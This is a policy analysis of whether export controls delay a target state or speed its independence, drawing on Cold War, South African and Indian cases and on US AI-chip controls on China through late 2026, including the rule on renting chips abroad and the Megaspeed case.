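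Suppose an imported chip costs $100 and a local company could make an equivalent for $250. While imports are legal, nobody buys the local chip. A ban pushes the price of smuggled imports to $300, so the local company gains customers. The government has a new reason to subsidise it, since nobody else will supply the country reliably. Engineers who used to install foreign equipment start developing substitutes for it.

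Manufacturers' costs usually fall with experience. If the local company's cost falls by 20 percent every time its cumulative output doubles, its chip will cost $100 once that output has grown about seventeenfold. Lifting the ban would then win back few customers for the sender, so neither the ban nor an offer to end it would have much influence.

This assumes that the import stays at $100. If foreign makers sell to the whole world and cut their price by 30 percent a year, the local company has to triple its cumulative output every year to keep pace. In a small country it would soon run out of customers. A ban also cuts local engineers off from the foreign suppliers who used to teach them and leaves other industries with worse tools, and the government may waste money on factories whose products are already obsolete when they come out.

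One rough way to judge a denial policy is to compare two spans of time. Let D be the number of years by which the policy delays the capability that the sender fears, and A the number of years by which it brings forward the target's independence from the sender's goods. Once the target is independent, the sender can no longer threaten to cut off supplies or offer to restore them. If a year of delay is worth x to the sender and a year of that leverage is worth y, the policy pays when

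x × D > y × A

A ban that delays a project by four years but brings the target's independence forward by ten is worthwhile only if the sender values a year of delay more than 2.5 times as much as a year of leverage. A coalition that expects the project to cause a catastrophe may well value delay that highly, while one that mainly wants to bargain may not. Nobody can directly observe the delay (D) or how far the ban advances independence (A), because both depend on what the target would have done without the ban.

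### The Soviet bloc and CoCom

The longest test came during the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which drew up lists of goods that its members would not sell to communist countries. The committee was not based on a treaty and lasted until 1994.

The Soviet Union responded partly by copying. In 1967 its government decided to imitate the System/360, a family of computers that IBM had begun delivering two years earlier, so that Soviet users could run the many programs written for it. The first copies, known as Ryad machines, appeared in 1972, seven years after the originals. Around 1977 the Soviet bloc began making copies of IBM's next family, which dated from 1970. After a decade of work the gap was still about seven years, and the copying had drawn engineers away from the Soviet Union's own designs.

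*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) attributes this pattern more to the Soviet economy than to CoCom. Managers had to meet output quotas, and trying new technology could make them fall short. By the time engineers had reproduced a Western factory, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise.

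Getting hold of Western technology was a smaller problem for the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology, and the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had supplied some 75 percent of the militarily significant Western items in Soviet hands. Some companies sold willingly, including Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which supplied the computer-controlled milling equipment that Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had at first refused, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

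Maurice Mountain, who had run the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet collection of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Mountain had reason to credit the controls, and the department had reason to stress theft because it wanted stricter enforcement. The controls probably delayed the Soviets by a few years at most. But they did not bring Soviet independence forward, because the computer industry went on relying on Western designs, so even a short delay may have been worthwhile.

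CoCom also strained the alliance behind it. After Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its controls to European companies that were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told those companies to keep supplying it. Controls can also lead friendly buyers to stop relying on the country that imposes them. American rules on satellite technology led foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts, and American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

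Lind and Mastanduno expect the American-led controls on China to be harder to sustain than CoCom's were. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with its bloc was at most 10 percent of their total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at once, but the United States now negotiates with each government separately, which has given Chinese companies time to stockpile.

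These objections apply fully to Belfield's coalition of American allies. They apply much less to a coalition that includes both the United States and China, because few holdouts would be an indispensable market for its members. An agreement like the MIRI draft would also give members common rules. CoCom's leaks would still be relevant, since its members broke export controls even against a country they feared.

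### South Africa's rifles and its missing jet engines

The UN Security Council urged states to stop selling arms to South Africa in 1963 and made the embargo mandatory in 1977. The government had expected this. In 1961 alone, South African companies obtained 127 licences to make foreign military equipment, and the state set up its own arms corporation later in the decade. By 1977, the country had steel, explosives and vehicle industries and a good deal of Italian and French know-how.

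An analyst quoted in Inter Press Service's *South Africa's Arms Industry Most Advanced in Global South* (2013) says that South African firms had little reason to design their own weapons until the 1977 embargo, because they could build foreign ones under licence. SIPRI's *Defence Industrial Adjustment* (1998) reports that domestic arms output, at 1985 prices, tripled from 567 million rand in 1975 to 1,705 million in 1980. That output equalled about a quarter of the government's spending on equipment in 1975, 96 percent in 1980 and about 62 percent in 1989. The comparison is rough because many home-built weapons contained foreign parts.

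According to *The making of arms in South Africa* (Dunne, 2006), the government pursued self-sufficiency in arms "irrespective of economic cost", and by the late 1980s the state corporation, Armscor, employed more than 30,000 people.

A profile published by the Federation of American Scientists describes South Africa as nearly self-sufficient in arms by 1989. The CIA's *South Africa's Defense Industry* (March 1989) gives a much less favorable assessment. South Africa made its own small arms and ammunition and two of the world's best howitzers, though most of its designs were copies or adaptations. It could not make modern combat aircraft without substantial foreign help, mainly because it could not make the engines. Only five countries had ever produced high-performance jet engines, and none wanted to be seen breaking the embargo.

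Armscor rebuilt its old French Mirage fighters as the Cheetah, whose engine gave at most 15,900 pounds of thrust. The Soviet-built MiG-23s on the other side in Angola had 27,500 pounds and were only slightly heavier, so the air force kept the Cheetahs out of the fighting. South Africa would have had to spread the huge cost of designing a new fighter over very few aircraft, and its manufacturing output was $13 billion, against $30 billion in South Korea and $200 billion in West Germany. It cancelled its fighter project in 1991 and ordered Swedish fighters in 1999. The end of the war in Angola had also made the project less urgent, but Dunne sees the later purchases of foreign weapons as an open admission that the country could not sustain a full arms industry.

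The embargo therefore caused little delay in rifles and artillery and hastened South Africa's self-sufficiency in them, but it delayed fighter aircraft by decades without making the country self-sufficient. The CIA lists South Africa's military deficiencies, along with the mounting cost of the fighting, among the main reasons the country accepted a regional peace settlement in 1988. Losing access to a few goods it could not replace seems to have influenced South Africa's policy, even though it could replace most of what the embargo covered.

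The industry also grew beyond supplying its own military, and Armscor's exports reached nearly $1 billion in 1987, with large sales to Iran, Iraq and Morocco. Human Rights Watch found that the covert networks that had smuggled technology into the country also moved its weapons out. A holdout that learned to make AI chips could likewise supply other holdouts.

### India's supercomputers and rocket engines

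Accounts differ on whether a US refusal prompted India's supercomputer programme. *C-DAC's PARAM* (Kuvelkar, 2019) gives the usual version, in which the United States denied India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting and India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own. But in November 1987 an Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that Washington had agreed to release the Cray XMP-14 and was withholding only the more powerful XMP-24. A document published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, attributes the programme to delays in getting a Cray and to a belief that India could do the work itself.

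C-DAC linked many cheaper processors instead of copying the Cray, which relied on a few very fast ones. Its PARAM 8000, finished in 1991, used processors from the British company Inmos. This gave India a replacement for the US-controlled Cray, built from parts that Washington did not control. The delay was only a few years, and India had the smaller Cray for part of that time. By the mid-1990s C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM machines, four of them abroad, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*.

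American companies then returned with much better Crays. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, suspected that the United States wanted to stop an Indian industry from developing, and C-DAC lost several key engineers to Silicon Graphics, Cray's new partner. Another person quoted in Down To Earth feared that India would neglect its own development once it could buy Crays, and then be refused again. Reopening trade can take customers and staff away from the industry that a ban created, so the sanctioning state may recover some of its leverage if it lifts the ban early.

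India is still only partly independent in supercomputing. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026), published by the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, reports that a national programme begun in 2015 has deployed 37 supercomputers with roughly half of their content made in India. The Indian content includes C-DAC's own network for connecting the machines, which the government's Press Information Bureau says is already in use in Pune.

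Rocket engines took much longer. In 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected that the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among suppliers to restrict missile exports, and imposed sanctions on both agencies in 1992. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell finished engines but not the technology. India started its own engine project in 1994. The engine failed its first flight test in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014.

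If the transfer had gone ahead, India might have been making these engines by about 2000. Denial probably delayed self-sufficiency by a decade or more in this case, so A was negative. Washington had blocked the means of making the engines, but India still had finished ones from Russia, which let it launch satellites from 2001 and reduced the pressure to hurry. The gain to American security was doubtful, since crews have to load the engines' fuel shortly before launch, which makes them poorly suited to missiles.

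Goswami credits restrictions with pushing India to become a competitive, low-cost launcher of satellites. That may be partly true, but India put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1980, seven years before the missile regime existed. He also reads the 2008 nuclear agreement between India and the United States as an admission that 34 years of nuclear restrictions had failed. India had certainly mastered the technology, but its mines could not supply its reactors with enough uranium, so the suppliers still had something to offer.

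### When denial lasts

In Goswami's framework, denial lasts longest when a few senders control the supply chain and cooperate closely, and the target has little research capacity and no other partners. He also considers China's large home market an advantage that most earlier targets lacked, which fits South Africa's trouble with aircraft. The table compares these cases with one in which China was the sender.

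| Denied good and target | Suppliers | Coalition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, Soviet bloc | Few, mostly in CoCom states | Broad but leaky | Copies about seven years behind |
| Rifles and artillery, South Africa | Many | Leaky | Home production and exports |
| Jet fighters, South Africa | Five makers of engines | Largely held for engines | Project cancelled |
| Supercomputers, India | Mainly American companies | Largely one state | Own machines within a few years, with imported processors |
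| Rocket engine technology, India | A handful of states | Russia yielded to American pressure | Own engine after about 20 years |
| Rare earths, Japan, from 2010 | Mainly China | One state | Dependence reduced within about five years, by Goswami's account |

The pattern broadly supports him, although six cases chosen for their fame cannot establish it. His nuclear examples are less convincing. He regards nuclear controls as the strongest kind, yet India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs. He calls Iraq in the 1980s a complete success for the senders, but Iraq bought much of what it wanted abroad, and it took a war and inspectors to end its programme. North Korea's failure to build an advanced chip industry, which he also cites, is a better example of a target that could not replace what it had lost.

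Goswami thinks that denial works less well in fast-moving fields, because advanced technology becomes common within a few years. The Soviet experience seems to show the opposite, since rapid progress kept the copiers behind. Both can be true because, as with the stockpile of chips described earlier, fast progress helps a sender that wants to stay ahead but not a regime that wants to keep everyone below a fixed limit.

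### What this means for AI chips

AI chips meet the condition of few suppliers better than almost any other good in the table, because only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. A small home market would also hurt most holdouts. Suppose a chip plant costs $20 billion and lasts five years, which comes to $4 billion a year. If it makes five million AI chips a year, the plant adds $800 to the cost of each. For a state that needed only 100,000 a year, the plant would add $40,000 to each, more than the 2025 price of an H100, before counting materials, staff or power.

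That price might not discourage a determined government. Four billion dollars a year is 0.4 percent of a trillion-dollar economy, and South Africa's leaders paid heavily for weapons they could have bought for less elsewhere. Lack of equipment and experience would be the greater obstacle. A capable space agency needed twenty years to master one kind of engine, so a middle power with no chip industry would probably need well over a decade to make competitive AI chips without foreign tools.

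The cases suggest that sanctions should treat chips and chipmaking tools differently. Banning only finished chips could hasten independence, because it gives local makers customers and leaves them access to the tools they need to supply those customers. The MIRI draft's tighter controls on equipment should reduce that risk. But its chip ban applies to any state that stays outside the regime, so the incentive to build a local industry starts at once. For targets with strong research, Goswami recommends limits of five to seven years on emerging technologies, followed by a review. Such short limits would fit poorly with a halt meant to last decades.

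India's supercomputers suggest that a state can get around chip controls faster by linking enough weaker chips than by reproducing the best one, though this takes more electricity and more difficult software. A regime that restricted only the most advanced chips would not prevent this. MIRI's use of H100-equivalents addresses part of the problem, because it counts total computing power regardless of the type of chip. Goswami expects controls on AI itself to be even weaker than controls on semiconductors, since algorithms and published models pass easily between countries and nobody can recall them.

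A coalition can also keep a state dependent by continuing to sell to it. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson's finding that imported Western chemical plants left the Soviet Union reliant on further imports instead of helping it become self-sufficient. Renting a holdout monitored computing power from data centres inside member states might likewise keep it dependent, because its own chip industry would lose customers. The coalition could then still threaten to cut off the supply.

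## China's chips and AI models under US export controls since 2019

China is harder to cut off from technology than South Africa or India was. It has more money, more engineers and a larger home market, and its companies were already training large AI models when the United States began restricting their access to chips. The US restrictions began with one company in 2019, and by the end of 2026 they also covered chips that never enter China.

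### From one company to a whole country

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, to its Entity List of foreign firms that American companies need a licence to supply. The same year the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading foundry. No Chinese chipmaker has received an EUV machine since.

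Huawei could still get its own chips after it was blacklisted, because it designed them and TSMC made them in Taiwan. In 2020 Washington cut off this supply by claiming authority over chips made abroad. Any foundry that used American equipment needed a licence to make Huawei's designs, and TSMC stopped making them in September. In December the department blacklisted SMIC as well.

In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls from particular companies to China as a whole. It restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including the H100, and of American tools for making advanced chips. The limit on chips depended partly on how fast they could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia designed the H800, an H100 with slower links, and legally sold it to Chinese customers for about a year. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*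 (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the rule replaced link speed with a measure of a chip's computing power relative to its area. BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to make resale harder. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their own chipmaking tools that year.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

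The Trump administration has since loosened some controls and tightened others. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the administration required licences for it. In July it promised to grant them, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25 percent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 15 January, moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It set conditions, including sufficient supply for American customers and independent testing in the United States.

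### The rule on rented chips

The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover selling that entity computing time. So a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could apparently rent one in Malaysia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips while Chinese demand for direct purchases fell. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years. He named ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google.

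BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to a company from China or another restricted country. A data centre that later starts such a service also needs a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos.

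The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. This explains why VOA reported a limit of about 330 advanced chips while *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gave 750. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives both figures.

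BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large job between connected sites. But the threshold is high by the MIRI draft's standards. At the speed assumed in the draft, 750 H100s would pass its prohibited training limit in about 15 days.

The restricted customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence wherever the customers are, unless the buyer is American and meets reporting rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also includes the United Arab Emirates among these destinations, with an exception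 for preapproved companies.

The rule's text ties its effective date to publication in the Federal Register, which took place on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) dated its press release 15 November, and the text became public on the 16th. An Associated Press report in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) described the rule as taking effect immediately. Data centres already serving restricted customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

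BIS also maintains that this kind of renting has been illegal since 2023. That will surprise many operators because, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules. The change gives companies that followed this advice less reason to rely on the new rule.

### Megaspeed

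The case behind the rule concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records reported in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. That sum would buy nearly 150,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices, though part of it must have gone to servers and networking. For comparison, Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000.

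American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also moved chips into China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal case but has disclosed no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms, including an Alibaba unit, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba called its unit's listing erroneous.

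Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision and the blacklisting. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that his department and several others had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but Commerce controlled the decision. Trump suggested that Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. A scandal probably ended the delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang (no relation), and returned less than two weeks later. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributes the new rule to that controversy. If one government took this long to act against one company in a friendly country, a coalition working by consensus could easily take longer.

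BIS did attach a deterrent threat to the rule, but aimed it at third countries, saying it would consider import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and blacklisting in countries that tolerate evasion. The early response was quick. Malaysia advised its data centres to cut links with the blacklisted firms, and Singapore's prime minister said his government was working with Washington, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Singapore had begun investigating Megaspeed well before the rule appeared, so the threat does not fully explain the response. Still, Miller's nuclear cases suggest that small states that import American technology would respond this way.

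### Denial without a demand

Washington did not use these controls to demand that China stop building AI, and it never offered to lift them if China did. BIS justified the 2023 rules as necessary to keep critical technology from China's military. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the 2024 rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry. The 2026 rule is meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

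China's experience with US export controls is evidence about denial, but it is only weak evidence about deterrence. If the Chinese government had halted every training run in 2023, it would have had no promise of relief. It would have faced the controls whether it built or abstained (r was about equal to p), so its decision to continue is not evidence that a threat of sanctions would fail. When Washington did relax its limits on the H20 and H200 chips, it was bargaining over trade, partly under pressure from China's restrictions on rare earths, and did not ask for limits on AI in return.

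### What happened to China's chips

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces chips in the 7-nanometre class, a generation TSMC began producing in 2018. Without EUV machines, it has to pattern the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, and each extra pass takes time and ruins some chips. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield (the share of chips that work) for Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 40 percent, double the level a year earlier. SMIC does not publish the figure, and newer estimates are scarce.

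SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, and its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity, up from 68.1 percent in early 2023. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes most of this growth to export controls, which keep Chinese orders away from TSMC. However, SMIC's co-chief executive said the latest surge came mostly from simpler parts, such as power-management chips, and not from AI processors. Capacity to make AI processors is short, and Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this shortage holds China back more immediately than chip design does.

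Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, and has about a seventh of the low-precision throughput of Nvidia's newer B300. These are rough figures from a trade news article, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). Huawei tries to make up the difference by connecting more chips. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Huawei says its next systems will link up to 100,000 chips, and that it has brought its Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter.

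Huawei also says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has verified this. Even if true, the claim is weak evidence of Ascend's quality, since Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China. Worldwide, Huawei remains far smaller than Nvidia, with about 3 percent of shipments in Voronoi's count.

Memory is a further bottleneck. China's CXMT has grown fast in ordinary memory, but no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells processors with its own brand of HBM and has not disclosed who makes it. A source told Reuters that Chinese companies have bought South Korean and American memory on the grey market since the 2024 controls, according to the Russian technology site CNews.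 Huawei's Ascend 950DT now costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), well above the $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025, so the controls have raised costs for Chinese buyers even where they can get domestic chips.

Lithography is the slowest part of China's chip effort. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A state-backed national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, roughly as much as its first two rounds together.

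In Epoch AI's data on large AI clusters in 2025, China had about 15 percent of the computing power and the United States had about 75 percent. The data cover only a fraction of the world's clusters and count them by location, so servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. But if China has 15 percent of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, it has more than 2 million. The controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, but still far more than any ceiling that MIRI would accept.

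### What happened to the models

Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese developers had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Trump's claim that the US leads by a year or more would put the gap near the top of that range. Such estimates rest mostly on test scores, and training on a better model's answers may improve a developer's scores more than its ability to make advances on its own.

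Most of the well-known Chinese models also depended on American hardware.

| Developer and models | Reported computing power | Claims about training on American models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) | 2,048 H800s for V3; still trains on Nvidia chips | Widely suspected |
| Alibaba: Qwen series | Relies heavily on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad | Anthropic alleges it |
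| Moonshot: Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2.5 (January 2026), K3 (July 2026) | Rents its computing power, from overseas providers first | Anthropic alleges it; Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from it |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu: GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Works with Huawei on Ascend systems; exact mix unclear | Anthropic alleges it |

DeepSeek's H800s were legal to buy when Nvidia sold them. The Information, cited by Cornelißen, reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. Blacklisted Chinese universities have also obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*). Chinese chips are mostly used for the lighter work of running finished models, but DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia could change that.

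The other American input is the model answers used in distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse. But Reuters journalists who examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements also concluded that Chinese models learn from American ones, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

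### The delays reported in November 2026

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but Reuters reported on November 26 that it was late. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 750 billion in GLM-5.4. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it cannot explain why the model was already late.

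Moonshot is more exposed because it rents so much computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all of its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to twelve or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up the loss. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, looked for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. According to the same report, it has also begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use.

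These are forecasts by unnamed insiders, and BIS may still grant licences. If the forecasts prove right and American laboratories keep their pace, a six-month delay would lengthen China's lag from seven months to about thirteen. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects safeguards against distillation to slow updates of existing models first, and limits on remote computing to hurt the large training runs behind new flagships.

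### Slowed, pushed towards independence, or supplied anyway

The argument that controls slowed China is strongest where China has no substitute for foreign technology. Without EUV machines or its own high-bandwidth memory, its industry makes fewer and weaker chips at higher prices, and Moonshot's reported difficulties suggest that domestic supply cannot yet replace rented computing power. It is harder to say how much this delayed Chinese models, because nobody can observe how they would have developed without controls. A lag of seven months might have been three, or it might have been the same.

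Others think the controls mainly hastened Chinese independence. SMIC's full order book supports this view, as does a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, whose firms planned to raise the domestic share of their spending on AI processors from 30 to 46 percent within a year. But China's ambition to make its own chips predates the controls. Beijing set up its chip fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the blacklisting. The controls gave local companies more customers, and Chinese regulators reinforced the effect when they steered buyers away from the H20. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, while China grows less vulnerable over time. In the terms used earlier for judging denial, the delay (D) comes soon and the lost leverage (A) later, so the controls suit a sender in a hurry better than one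 that hopes to negotiate in ten years.

The controls may also have leaked too much to test whether sanctions deter. Chinese developers bought H800s with Washington's permission, rented newer chips abroad until November 2026, and received smuggled ones throughout. Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* that prosecutors had recently charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, a common configuration, those would hold about 7,300 chips. Huawei's progress also relied on leaks. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies, the bare chips inside the package, for front companies for Huawei.

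This objection seems right about Chinese models up to Kimi K3, which show what developers could do with restricted but substantial access to American chips. It is a weaker defence of denial, since a future coalition would also face middlemen, hesitant officials and companies that want to sell. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs near the level of Western ones. The closing of the rental market should make the result clearer.

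A successful Chinese chip industry could also supply other states outside an AI regime. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That may discourage companies that depend on American technology, but a state already under American sanctions would have less to lose. For now, Huawei says it has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home, though it may supply limited numbers to countries with an urgent need. Once the shortage eases, a state outside the regime that the United States had cut off could buy from Huawei, and only Beijing could stop the sale.

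## AI's place in the civilian economy and the difficulty of targeting sanctions

American export controls apply to an AI chip almost regardless of what the buyer plans to do with it. The chips that train a frontier model can also run search engines, detect card fraud and read medical scans. A government that wants to stop only the training has to decide how much civilian use it is willing to block as well. Every dual-use technology poses this problem to some degree, but some are much easier to sanction than others.

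### Two scales for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses come from the same development work, where states put it, and how fast an owner could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high on integration.

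Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about arms control inspections. When outsiders cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, an agreement needs intrusive inspections. When the technology is also highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy, those inspections would expose military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where states reject most kinds of agreement.

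Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapons technologies, rating some more than once because the technology had changed, which made 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone. Four of those, including cyber weapons and recent drones, produced no agreement, and the fifth, biological weapons, produced a ban with no means of verifying it. They judged that 23 of the 29 cases strongly supported their theory, but they themselves rated both the technologies and the outcomes, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

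The last column below uses the same scales to help show how precisely a coalition could aim sanctions, a question Vaynman and Volpe do not discuss.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely does the civilian economy use it? | What senders can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Partly. Most power reactors need less than 5 percent enrichment and a bomb about 90, but one plant can make both | Little, mainly as reactor fuel | Enrichment equipment, while still selling finished fuel |
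| Reactors | Poorly without inspectors, since a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium | Little, apart from electricity | Reactors, fuel and servicing |
| Chemicals | Poorly, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses | Very widely | A short list of ingredients, with checks on buyers |
| Aircraft | Easily in most cases | Widely | Fighters and their engines, while still selling airliners |
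| AI chips and data centres | Poorly | Widely, and more each year | Little that civilian users do not also need |

Vaynman and Volpe treat uranium and reactors as one nuclear category. Its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, but it is little integrated with the rest of the economy or the military. They think this isolation explains why governments accepted the IAEA's inspections, since an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's other industries or its army. The same isolation can make nuclear technology easier to target with sanctions. The arms embargo on South Africa relied instead on the distinction between military and civilian aircraft, keeping modern fighters from the air force while the national airline went on flying foreign airliners.

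AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone. Their online appendix rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. AI is hard to distinguish because civilian and prohibited projects use the same servers, often in the same building, and much of the same research. An operator can convert a cluster from one to the other by starting a different program. AI is also becoming part of so many products that a sanction on it would affect most industries.

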